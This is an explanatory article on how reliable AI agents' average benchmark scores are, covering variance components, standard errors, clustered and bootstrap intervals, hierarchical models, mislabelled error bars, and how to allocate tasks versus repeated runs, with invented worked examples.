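# How reliable an AI agent's average score is on open-ended tasks, and how to compare scores from different judges and venues

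## What an average score measures and why it varies

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps. It might search the web, read what it finds, run code and then pick its next step. Many agents now produce long work, such as research reports, scientific papers and the code for experiments. To compare agents, developers and researchers give each one the same set of tasks, have people or AI models score the results, and publish the average. An agent with an average of 68 then ranks above one with 65, but readers can't tell from the averages alone whether the gap reflects a real difference between the agents or the luck of the particular tasks, attempts and judges.

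### From a task to a score

An open-ended task, such as a market analysis, has no answer key that a program can check a response against, so somebody has to decide what quality means before any agent starts work. *QUEST* (2026), a project that trains research agents, includes a strategic analysis of Apple's folding iPhone among its open-ended tasks. A report on that question is scored on following instructions, comprehensiveness, readability and insight, with the largest weight (0.34) on insight because the question requires an argument. For a how-to question about a stock index, more of the weight goes to comprehensiveness and following instructions.

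A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run produces a different report. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes ten runs of one commercial research agent on an identical prompt. It measures the overlap between each pair of reports as the number of items in both divided by the number in either. The median overlap was about 12% for named entities, such as organisations and AI models, and about 1% for cited web pages. These figures show that content varies between runs, but not how much quality varies, because two reports with different sources can be equally good.

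*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) comes closer to that, with scores for agents assigned to further train a small language model. On six of its ten measures, two runs by the same agent differed nearly as much as runs by different agents. On one of these six, the average gap was 0.16 between runs by the same agent and 0.18 between runs by different agents.

The finished report then goes to a judge, a person or AI model that gives it a score. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, an AI judge marks each requirement on a weighted list as pass or fail. The task score is the weight of the requirements met divided by the total weight. With three requirements weighted 5, 3 and 2, a report that meets the first and the last scores 7 out of 10. The benchmark averages the task scores, counting every task equally however long its list. An agent's mean score is its average over tasks, and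 over runs and judges when there are several.

### Chance error and systematic error

JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of an error that varies unpredictably when a measurement is repeated. It defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. Random errors fall on both sides of the true value and tend to cancel in a long average. An analyst who knows the size of a systematic error can subtract it, but averaging does not reduce it. If a judge gives every long report five points too many, the average over a thousand long reports will still be five points too high.

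*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) shows mathematically that an AI judge's average bias is a separate term in the error. Neither more calls to the judge nor more answers from the agent reduce it. The bias is also hard to estimate without trusted labels from another source, and people use AI judges largely to avoid producing such labels.

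Whether an error counts as chance or systematic depends on what gets repeated. A strict judge who takes six points off everything produces a systematic error when doing all the scoring. With twenty judges, some strict and some lenient, much of the error cancels, but the effect of any preference they all share remains. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) point out in *CyclicJudge* that a bias common to a whole panel becomes part of the panel's average, so comparing the judges with one another cannot reveal it.

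### Variance, standard error and confidence interval

If five reports by one agent score 54, 54, 60, 66 and 66, their mean is 60. The variance is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of scores. Here that is 144 divided by 4, or 36. Dividing by 5 would underestimate the variance on average, because the mean comes from the same five scores. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 6 points, and describes how far a single score typically lies from the mean.

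The standard error is the typical distance between a mean score and the value it estimates, when that distance comes only from chance in the sampling. For independent scores, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, so for the five reports it is 6/√5, or about 2.7 points. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives a medical example in which 36 people have a mean blood sugar of 106 with a standard deviation of 30, so the standard error is 30/√36, or 5. With 144 people, the standard deviation would stay near 30, because measuring more people does not change how much they vary, and the standard error would fall to about 2.5.

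A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the mean to 1.96 above it. Habibzadeh rounds the multiplier to 2 and gets 96 to 116. Over very many studies, 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true value, if every assumption behind them held. Reading a single interval as a 95% chance that the true value lies between 96 and 116 is one of the common mistakes listed in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016). One of the assumptions is that there is no systematic error, so five hundred reports scored by the strict judge would give a narrow interval around the wrong value.

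When influences on a score are independent, their variances add up but their standard deviations do not. If one influence has a standard deviation of 8 points and another has 4, their combined variance is 64 + 16 = 80, so their combined standard deviation is about 8.9 points rather than 12. This lets an analyst split the variance in scores among the influences and see how much each one contributes.

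### The parts of a score

Educational testing has long worked this way with essay marks. Classical test theory had a single, undivided error term. Generalizability theory splits the error among raters, tasks and occasions, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains before applying the method to human and AI scores on a Chinese language exam. For an agent that writes reports, the split looks like this:

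score = overall level + agent + task + agent-by-task + run + judge severity + agent-by-judge + rescoring noise

The overall level is the average across all agents, tasks and judges. Every other term is a number of points above or below that average.

- The agent term is how much better or worse this agent's reports are in the long run, which is what a comparison of agents is meant to find.
- The task term is difficulty that all agents share. A subject with few public sources leads to weaker reports whoever writes them.
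- The agent-by-task term covers an agent's particular strengths and gaps. One agent may handle company accounts well and clinical trials badly, beyond the general difficulty of either.
- The run term is how one attempt happened to go, for instance whether the agent came across the key document or missed it.
- Judge severity is a judge's tendency to score everything lower or higher than other judges do.
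- The agent-by-judge term is what remains of a judge's disagreement about one agent after severity is removed, such as a liking for its terse style.
- Rescoring noise is the change when the same judge scores the same report again.

In an invented example, a score of 58 is the sum of an overall level of 60, a good agent (+5), a hard task (−9) that suits this agent (+4), an unlucky run (−6), a lenient judge (+3) who slightly dislikes the agent's style (−1), and a generous reading on the day (+2). The analyst sees only the total and needs repetition to separate the parts. If each agent attempts each task only once, the analyst can't distinguish a bad run from a task that doesn't suit the agent.

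Published models separate different sources of variation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) has terms for the system under test, the task, the judge and every combination of these. It has no term for runs, because its repeats are second and third scorings of the same text. Zhu and colleagues include a run term but combine every judge interaction in a remainder. The sum above takes its run term from Zhu and colleagues and its agent-by-judge term from Anand, and has no term for judges disagreeing about particular tasks.

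That omission is sometimes an oversimplification. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), a study of AI judges with assigned personas, overall differences between judges accounted for 1% of the variance or less. Between 70% and 75% was a remainder that mixes noise with disagreement between judges that varies by task.

### An invented example

In this example, several report-writing agents each attempt 30 tasks twice. One judge scores each report once, from 0 to 100, so each agent's mean is based on 60 scores. All the numbers in the table are invented.

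| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation (points) | Separate draws behind one agent's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared task difficulty | 108 | 10.4 | 30 tasks |
| Agent-by-task | 36 | 6 | 30 tasks |
| Run-to-run | 64 | 8 | 60 runs |
| Rescoring noise | 16 | 4 | 60 scorings |
| Judge severity | 36 | 6 | 1 judge |
| Agent-by-judge | 4 | 2 | 1 judge |

All other interactions are zero. The agent term has no row because it is the quantity being measured, not a source of error. The variances for shared difficulty and agent-by-task add up to the between-task variance, 108 + 36 = 144, so one agent's expected score varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 12 points. All six rows add up to 264, so a single score of a single report typically lies about 16 points from the agent's long-run average over tasks, runs and judges.

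The last column matters as much as the variances because averaging over 60 runs cancels out much of the good and bad luck in individual runs, but not the judge's severity. That severity is a single draw, and it is the same in all 60 scores.

Real variances can differ considerably from these. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, differences between repeated trials were the largest source of variance, accounting for 40% to 80% of it on measures graded by an AI judge. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the variance of Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, was zero between runs and 0.39 between tasks. Evaluators therefore have to measure the variances of the benchmark they are using instead of borrowing them from another.

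### These tasks, or tasks like them

The mean of the 60 scores is the best estimate of both how well the agent does on these 30 tasks and how well it would do on similar tasks, but the uncertainty is different for each.

If the average is meant to describe only these 30 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no error. The random error then comes from variation between runs and noise in rescoring, and enough repetition would shrink both towards zero. If the average is meant to describe similar tasks as well, the between-task variance of 144 also adds error, because a different 30 tasks might have been easier or harder. More runs on the same 30 tasks do not reduce this error.

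*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the test's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the wider population "generalized accuracy". *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) includes a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, in which the average success rate was 48%. The standard error was 2.0 percentage points from the attempts alone and 7.3 once it included the choice of tasks.

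A company that needs the same 30 reports every month can reasonably ask only how well an agent writes those reports. Most published claims are wider, since "this agent writes better reports" is rarely meant to apply to 30 particular reports. The wider claim depends on the tasks resembling a random sample from a larger population, but benchmark builders often pick tasks deliberately. Milletarì and Kundu call random sampling of tasks a modelling assumption and note that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. For example, scores on 30 questions about company finance don't support a conclusion about medical reports, however small the standard error.

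### This judge, or judges of this kind

The same choice applies to judges. If the goal is to estimate the average score this judge would give the agent's reports, the judge's severity and its particular liking for the agent are part of that average. If the goal is to estimate the average score that judges of this kind would give, both are error, and with a single judge, averaging reduces neither. The example's variances for them, 36 and 4, are invented. They could not be estimated from one judge's scores, which contain no information about how other judges would differ.

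Zhu and colleagues estimate the average score from a fixed panel of five AI judges, so the choice of judges adds no error once all five have scored everything. But Anand treats judges as a sample from a larger population, so using five judges still leaves a fifth of the agent-by-judge variance.

Which judges that universe includes can change the result a good deal. Anand first used nine AI judges, then dropped three: a deliberately weak one, an outdated one and a duplicate reached through another provider. The reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in agents' mean scores that comes from real differences between agents. On MT-Bench, dropping the three judges raised the highest coefficient that a single judge could reach with unlimited tasks from 0.60 to 0.80. The conversations and scoring instructions were the same in both calculations, so Anand regards a reliability figure as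 undetermined unless the universe of judges is stated.

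## Computing the uncertainty of one agent's average

Suppose an analyst wants to know how well an agent would do on tasks like those in the test, with the same judge scoring them. Computing the standard error of the agent's average takes three steps:

1. Average the scores within each task, so that every task contributes one number.
2. Take the standard deviation of these task averages.
3. Divide it by the square root of the number of tasks.

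If two reports on one task score 58 and 66, the task counts once, as 62. Miller recommends this procedure for questions that a model answers several times. It doesn't require separate estimates of the between-task and run-to-run variances, because the spread of the task averages already reflects both.

In the invented example the variances are known, so an analyst can work out the result in advance. Both runs on a task face the same difficulty, so averaging them leaves the between-task variance at 144. It halves the run-to-run variance from 64 to 32 and the rescoring noise from 16 to 8. The standard error is therefore

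√(144 + 32 + 8) / √30 = 13.56 / 5.48 = 2.48 points

More runs per task would shrink only the 32 and the 8.

A tempting shortcut is to pool all 60 scores and treat them as independent:

√(144 + 64 + 16) / √60 = 14.97 / 7.75 = 1.93 points

The figure of 1.93 is too small because two reports on the same hard task both tend to score low, so the second adds little information about how the agent would do on other tasks. A supposed 95% interval based on 1.93 would contain the true value only about 87% of the time.

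For a claim about these 30 tasks alone, the standard error is √((32 + 8)/30), or 1.15 points, so the pooled figure is too large. With real data, the analyst would calculate this standard error from the differences between runs on the same task.

How to test the pooled method therefore depends on which claim the average is meant to support. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics platform MathArena, describes a test for the narrower claim. The researchers kept the questions fixed, simulated 1,000 new evaluations with four answers per question, and counted how often each type of 95% interval contained the true average. The pooled interval, which MathArena uses, contained it 95.99% of the time. An interval that estimated each question's variance from its own results contained it only 87.75% of the time, probably because a question with four correct answers out of four then seems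 to have no variance. Neither figure applies to claims about new questions.

### From standard error to interval

If the invented agent's mean score is 62, the usual multiplier of 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 62 ± 4.9, or 57.1 to 66.9. That multiplier comes from the normal distribution and applies when the standard deviation is known. Here the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from the same 30 task averages, and the estimate is typically off by about 13%.

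The t-distribution allows for this. Its multiplier depends on the number of tasks. For 30 tasks it is 2.045, so the interval becomes 62 ± 5.1, or 56.9 to 67.1. The change is small here but matters more with fewer tasks. The coverage figures below assume that the task averages follow a bell curve.

| Number of tasks | t multiplier for a 95% interval | How often an interval using 1.96 contains the true value |
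|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | 81% |
| 10 | 2.262 | 92% |
| 30 | 2.045 | 94% |
| 100 | 1.984 | 95% |

Real task averages are often lopsided. An agent might usually score in the 70s but score zero on one task in forty. A test of 30 tasks has nearly an even chance of including no such task, and its interval will then be too high and too narrow. No multiplier fixes this, but a plot of the task averages at least shows whether one or two tasks account for much of the spread.

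### When tasks come in groups

The three steps assume that the tasks are independent, but a benchmark may contain several questions about one company or document. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 tasks collected from seven companies that use AI agents. Twenty of these are purchasing problems of one type, 14 are market reports that follow a template, and 10 involve working out visit dates for clinical trials. An agent that misunderstands one of the purchasing problems may well misunderstand others, so the 94 tasks could provide much less information than 94 unrelated ones.

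The clustered standard error allows for this. The analyst subtracts the overall mean from each task average and adds up the resulting deviations within each group. The next step is to square each group's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of tasks:

clustered standard error = √(sum over groups of (total deviation in the group)²) / number of tasks

The result is close to the ordinary standard error when the tasks in a group have nothing in common, because their deviations partly cancel. If the scores in each group all rise or fall together, each group counts as a single task.

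Miller computed the standard error with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of 3.05. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. It was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, which has three or four questions per passage.

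Suppose the 30 tasks in the invented example cover ten companies, with three tasks each, and that differences between companies account for 60 of the between-task variance of 144. Because the groups are of equal size, the analyst can average the task scores within each company. The company averages have a variance of 60 + (184 − 60)/3, or 101.3, so the standard error is √101.3/√10 = 3.18 points instead of 2.48. With only ten independent numbers, the t multiplier is 2.262 and the interval widens from ±5.1 to ±7.2.

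The same logic applies to averaging the runs within a task, where each task is a group of runs. The general rule is to count the largest independent units. If those units are AlphaEval's seven companies, there are too few for the clustered formula to be reliable.

### Small benchmarks and pass/fail scores

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against normal-distribution intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate simulated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests.

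Pass/fail scores cause a problem because their variance depends on the pass rate. If an agent passes all 20 tasks, the observed variance is zero and the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet an agent with a true pass rate of 90% would pass all 20 about one time in eight. On a real test with 20 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found some intervals with zero width and others that extended below 0% or above 100%.

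For a single pass rate, they recommend either a Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval as a replacement. The Wilson interval contains the pass rates that fit the observed result, using the variance that each rate would imply. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which pass rates are plausible and updates it with the results. If the assumption is that every rate is equally plausible, the interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 99.9%. In the simulations, both methods came close to 95%.

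With small sets of grouped questions, intervals from the clustered standard error also missed the true rate too often. Only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each group worked at every set size.

These simulations all used pass/fail results or measures built from them, so neither the 92.5% figure nor the threshold of a few hundred questions applies to reports scored from 0 to 100. The t interval is a reasonable default for an average of graded scores, provided the plot shows no extreme skew. Graded scores rarely have zero variance, and the interval is exact for any number of tasks if the task averages follow a bell curve. Wilson or Bayesian intervals suit pass/fail statements such as "24 of the 30 reports were good enough to send to a client".

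Both simple versions assume one result per task. For repeated pass/fail attempts, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) models how pass rates vary across tasks and derives intervals meant for small numbers of attempts.

The opposite mistake is to apply the pass/fail formula to graded scores, which tends to make intervals too wide. Miller found this mistake in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. For the invented agent, the formula would treat a mean of 62 as a 62% pass rate and give a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/30), or 8.9 points, more than three times the correct 2.48.

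### Bootstrapping over tasks

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling from the data. A computer draws 30 task averages at random from the 30 in the test, putting each back after drawing it, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It records the mean and repeats this, say, 10,000 times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the recorded means.

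The computer has to draw whole tasks, each with all its runs. If it draws from the 60 separate scores, it reproduces the pooled standard error of 1.93. If it keeps every task and draws only among the runs, the interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If the tasks are grouped, it has to draw whole groups.

The bootstrap assumes that the tasks are independent and represent the wider population well, though it does not assume a bell curve. It cannot account for a rare crash that never happened in the test. Its intervals are also slightly too narrow, because its standard error is a little small (it would be about 2.44 in the invented example) and this simple version has no correction like the t multiplier. In the pass/fail simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small tests, even with 10,000 draws.

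Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average. It is more useful for results whose uncertainty has no simple formula, such as a median. For example, AlphaEval's overall score is the average of six subject averages, with 11 to 23 tasks per subject. A bootstrap can draw tasks separately within each subject and recompute the overall score each time.

An analyst can test a bootstrap, or any other interval method, by inventing a population of task scores with a known average and realistic skew. The analyst then draws many samples of 30 tasks from it, computes an interval for each sample, and counts how often the interval contains the known average.

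### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model describes the parts of a score with equations and estimates all the parts together. The analyst has to choose a distribution for each part, such as a bell curve for the differences between tasks. Each task's estimate then uses results from the other tasks as well as its own runs, which statisticians call partial pooling.

In the invented example, suppose the agent averages 82 on one task and 62 overall. Some of that 20-point difference is probably luck. The between-task variance is 144 and the variance from runs and rescoring is 40, so the model keeps 144/184, or 78%, of the difference and estimates the agent's long-run score on this task at about 78. With only one run, it would keep 64% and estimate about 75.

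Partial pooling makes little difference for the overall average in this example because every task has two runs. The model would give a standard error close to 2.48. Partial pooling helps more when some tasks have many runs and others have few, or when the analyst wants results by subject or an estimate of each variance.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for such models. In its first case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A plain average over all questions would be about 78%, because most were about reasoning. The hierarchical model put the overall figure midway between the two subjects, which amounts to choosing to count them equally. An analyst can make the same choice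 by averaging the two subject averages.

Luettgau and colleagues also warn that conventional standard errors are much narrower than their model's 95% intervals. Much of this gap comes from comparing a single standard error with an interval that extends nearly two standard errors on each side of the average. For coding, going 1.96 conventional standard errors on each side gives 44% to 50%, and their model gives 44% to 49%. On these large sets the two methods agree about each subject but differ on the overall figure, because the hierarchical model's interval also allows for variation between subjects. Two subjects provide very little information about that variation, so the width of the overall interval depends heavily on the model's starting assumptions.

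In the *HiBayES* case with AI agents, a standard pass/fail distribution fitted the results poorly. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, agents tended to pass a given task on all of their attempts or on none. A distribution that allowed for this extra variation predicted the data better. All the worked cases in the paper use pass/fail results, so an analyst with scores from 0 to 100 has to choose and check a different distribution.

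Luettgau and colleagues recommend several checks. Before fitting the model, the analyst simulates scores from the starting assumptions to see whether those scores are plausible. The software then searches for plausible parameter values from several starting points, and the searches should give similar results. The analyst next simulates scores from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. If many simulated reports score above 100, or none score zero although several real ones did, the chosen distribution is wrong. Refitting with different starting assumptions shows how much the result depends on them.

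*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) compares hierarchical models with simpler methods, using results from 22 language models on three question-and-answer tests. It is the full study behind the NIST distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the methods gave similar averages but different intervals. A simple average with one answer per question gave the widest intervals, averaging several answers per question first gave narrower ones, and the hierarchical model gave the narrowest. NIST adds that the model must be well specified, because an interval narrowed by wrong assumptions understates the uncertainty.

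The model also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions. On the set about tables of data, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their scores varied more from question to question. Running each question more times would therefore help less on that set.

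*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a hierarchical model to 29,923 pass/fail results from nine agent benchmarks and 54 language models, and reports the model's starting assumptions and checks. Partial pooling helps most where there are few results, as was the case for many combinations of language model and benchmark. For one agent with two runs on each of 30 tasks, the three-step calculation gives nearly the same answer as a hierarchical model and is easier to check.

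### Mislabelled intervals

A correct calculation can still mislead if the reader doesn't know whether the number after the ± sign is a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a 95% interval.

Ian Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that AI companies usually draw error bars of one standard error each way. These bars contain the true value about 68% of the time, but readers assume they are nearly certain to contain it. For the invented agent, the bar would run from 59.5 to 64.5, about half the width of the 95% interval.

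Error bars are often unlabeled or vaguely labeled. Arawjo cites results from Scale AI with an unexplained ±, and a chart from Anthropic labeled "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems," which does not give the confidence level. If "within problems" means resampling the attempts at each problem, the bars also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. By contrast, the evaluation group METR labels its error bars as 95% intervals.

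*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI judges assess agents' work. It reports 77.34 ± 1.36 for its best judge over three runs, but neither the heading nor the caption of the results table defines the ±. If 1.36 is half the width of a 95% interval, the uncertainty is ±1.4 points. If it is a standard deviation, the 95% t interval is ±3.4 points, and if it is a standard error, the interval is ±5.9 points.

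AlphaEval appears to mislabel intervals of one standard deviation either side of the mean as 95% confidence intervals. Lu and colleagues ran their best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, three times on all 94 tasks. They report a mean of 64.41, a standard deviation of 1.83 and a "95% CI" of 62.58 to 66.24, which is exactly 64.41 ± 1.83. The intervals for all six subjects in the table match this pattern. In human resources, for instance, the mean is 35.91, the standard deviation is 2.14 and the interval is 33.77 to 38.05.

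With three runs, the standard error is 1.83/√3, or 1.06, and the t multiplier is 4.303. The 95% interval is 64.41 ± 4.55, or 59.9 to 69.0, about 2.5 times as wide as the published interval. If run averages follow a bell curve, intervals computed the published way would contain the agent's long-run average about 77% of the time.

Lu and colleagues say the narrow intervals confirm that the ranking of agents is reproducible. But they repeated the test for only one agent. The next two in the ranking scored 61.85 and 61.31, which are below the published interval but inside the corrected one. A paired comparison on the same tasks would be needed to decide whether the agents differ. Even the corrected interval covers only variation between runs, because all three runs used the same 94 tasks. To estimate how the agent would do on similar work from other companies, an analyst would need the 94 task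 averages and a record of which tasks belong together.

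## Choosing the number of tasks and runs

An evaluator can use 60 runs for one attempt at each of 60 tasks, two at each of 30, or three at each of 20. The resulting averages differ in precision. With rough estimates of the variances, the evaluator can calculate by how much before starting any runs.

### Spending a fixed number of runs

Suppose an agent attempts each of M tasks K times, and one judge scores every run once. B is the between-task variance, and W is the within-task variance, which combines run-to-run variance and rescoring noise. In the invented example, B is 144 and W is 64 + 16 = 80.

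As in the earlier calculation with two runs, averaging the K scores on one task leaves B as it is and cuts W to W/K, so one task average has a variance of B + W/K. The mean score averages M of these, and if the tasks are independent draws from a larger population, then

variance of the mean = (B + W/K) / M

Milletarì and Kundu derive the same formula for pass/fail results. The standard error is its square root.

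| Plan for 60 runs (invented example) | Variance of the mean | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, one run each | (144 + 80)/60 = 3.73 | 1.93 |
| 30 tasks, two runs each | (144 + 40)/30 = 6.13 | 2.48 |
| 20 tasks, three runs each | (144 + 26.7)/20 = 8.53 | 2.92 |

The 1.93 in the first row matches the earlier pooled figure, which is correct here because the 60 runs cover 60 different tasks.

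The ranking of the three plans does not depend on the invented numbers. For a fixed total of N runs, the variance equals (K × B + W)/N, which grows with K whenever tasks differ at all. With 30 tasks, the standard error can't fall below √(144/30), or 2.19 points, no matter how many times each task is run. Adding ten new tasks with two runs each lowers it to 2.14 with only 20 extra runs.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *UNSATZ*, made this calculation for a real benchmark in which agents run experiments on 80 simulated systems and try to work out the equations behind them. Three runs on each of 27 systems would estimate an agent's solve rate with 1.4 to 2.0 times the variance of one run on each of 80. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar result for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Differences between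 questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the paper recommends using all 200 available questions before adding alternative wordings of the prompt.

### When only these tasks matter

For a claim about these particular tasks, the standard error does not depend on B and is √(W/(M × K)). With 30 tasks, it falls from 1.15 points with two runs per task to 0.73 with five and 0.49 with eleven.

Running every task the same number of times may not be the best use of the money, because some tasks give the same result every time. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent on each of 32 combinations of scenario and user persona. The agent passed formal verification in all five runs on 15 combinations, failed in all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

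*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) shows that the most precise plan for a fixed set of tasks gives each task a number of runs proportional to the standard deviation of its results, while still counting every task equally in the final average. If half the tasks never varied and the other half all varied equally, moving every repeat to the second half would halve the variance of the mean. The evaluator has to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot on every task, and two matching pilot runs are weak evidence that a task is stable. The evaluator also has to decide in advance how much weight to give the pilot results, because otherwise reusing them can bias the average.

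### When a new task costs more than a run

So far a task has cost nothing beyond its runs. A good open-ended task may need an expert to write the brief, gather material and draw up scoring instructions. Suppose that preparing one costs c times as much as one run with its scoring. Measured in runs, the whole evaluation costs M × (c + K), so a fixed budget pays for fewer tasks as K rises. The variance is then proportional to

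(B + W/K) × (c + K) = Bc + W + BK + Wc/K

Only the last two terms depend on K. BK grows with each repeat and Wc/K shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

cheapest K = √(c × W/B)

If a task costs as much as four runs, the best number of runs per task in the invented example is √(4 × 80/144), or about 1.5. Runs come in whole numbers, so the evaluator has to compare one with two. A budget worth 180 runs pays for 36 tasks with one run each (standard error 2.49), 30 tasks with two (2.48), or 25 tasks with three (2.61), so the choice between one and two runs makes little difference.

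The cost ratio falls when several agents take the same test, because the cost of preparing it is divided among them. If preparing a task costs as much as four runs, testing eight agents brings that down to half a run per agent, and one run per task is then the cheapest way to estimate each agent's average.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies the formula to programming problems, where the measured ratio of W to B was 0.28. It concludes that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, the point where the formula gives exactly one run. That is a little optimistic, because the number of runs must be whole, and two runs beat one only when this cost ratio, c, exceeds 2B/W, or about seven. The five runs per problem used in that evaluation would be the cheapest choice only if a problem cost about 88 times as much as an attempt.

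Repeating some tasks also lets the analyst separate B from W. One run per task is enough to compute the standard error for the wider claim, but without repeats the analyst can't compute the standard error for the fixed set or apply the cost formula. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the problem with 880 coding tasks and five planned runs of each. If all five results agreed on every task, one run per task would give the exact score, but an evaluator with only one run per task can't know that they would agree.

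A compromise is to repeat a random subset of the tasks. In the invented example, 60 runs could cover 40 tasks once and another ten twice. The standard error would be 2.08 instead of 1.93. The ten pairs would give an estimate of W, but it would typically be off by about 45%.

### How much results vary between runs

These plans depend on W, and published measurements of W range from near zero to more than the variance between tasks. Some of these measurements come from pass/fail scores and others from graded scores, which behave differently.

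*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues where automated tests decide whether each fix passes. The runs covered 12 combinations of three language models, two scaffolds (the program around a model that gives it tools) and two randomness settings, with each combination run ten times on all 500 issues. Within a combination, the ten pass rates had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points (median 1.5), and the highest and lowest differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

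The spread is only 1.5 points because the score is an average over 500 tasks. A single result on one task has an implied standard deviation of about 34 points, so the average over 30 similar tasks would vary by about 6 points from pass to pass.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated that each agent needs about 16 × (standard deviation/gap)² complete passes for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that means 9 passes for a gap of 2 points and 36 for a gap of 1 point. These counts apply only to the same 500 issues.

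UNSATZ is also pass/fail. Ji and colleagues ran two cheaper agents three times on all 80 systems, with fresh measurement noise each time. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash solved 18, 18 and 16 systems, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 17, 16 and 15. Although these totals were steady, 12% of the later results differed from the first result on the same system. On a subset of 20 systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 11, 13 and 13, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 9, 8 and 12. For these two stronger agents, 22% of the later results differed from the first. They were less consistent partly because they solved about half the systems, and a pass/fail result varies most when success is as likely as failure.

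Ji and colleagues report the intraclass correlation for each agent, B/(B + W), which is the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between tasks. It ranged from 0.45 for GPT-6 Astra to 0.69 for Gemini, so W/B ranged from about 1.2 to 0.45. At a cost ratio of 4, the cheapest number of runs per task would be between 1.3 and 2.2, so five would be too many even for the least consistent of these agents.

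Graded scores can make it just as hard to rank agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents one open-ended task, improving a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late. They ran six pairings of an agent program with a language model 52 times each. The score was the delivered program's AUC on a million hidden flights, which is the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. A computer did the scoring, and retraining a delivered program changed its AUC by only about 0.0002 in the cases they checked, so nearly all the variation came from the agents' work.

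Among runs that obeyed the task's data rules, the median pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also compared agents on the same model using every possible set of three runs from each. The agent with the lower long-run average scored higher in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pair. They estimate that detecting the widest gap between agents on one model would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent, depending on the model. They chose those gaps after seeing the results, so the measured gaps are probably larger than the true ones.

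Even that many runs would measure performance on only one task. When the same researchers tested the delivered programs on flights from the following year, the advantage of a larger language model over a smaller one shrank from 0.0091, which was clearly distinguishable from chance, to 0.0027.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on 32 scientific programs by the share of running time they save, with zero for an incorrect program. Over three complete passes, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Tencent's Hy4-Preview. Timing and checking the same finished programs again moved the average by about 1.5 points. For GPT-6 Astra, scoring therefore accounts for roughly a third of the variance, and the agent accounts for the rest.

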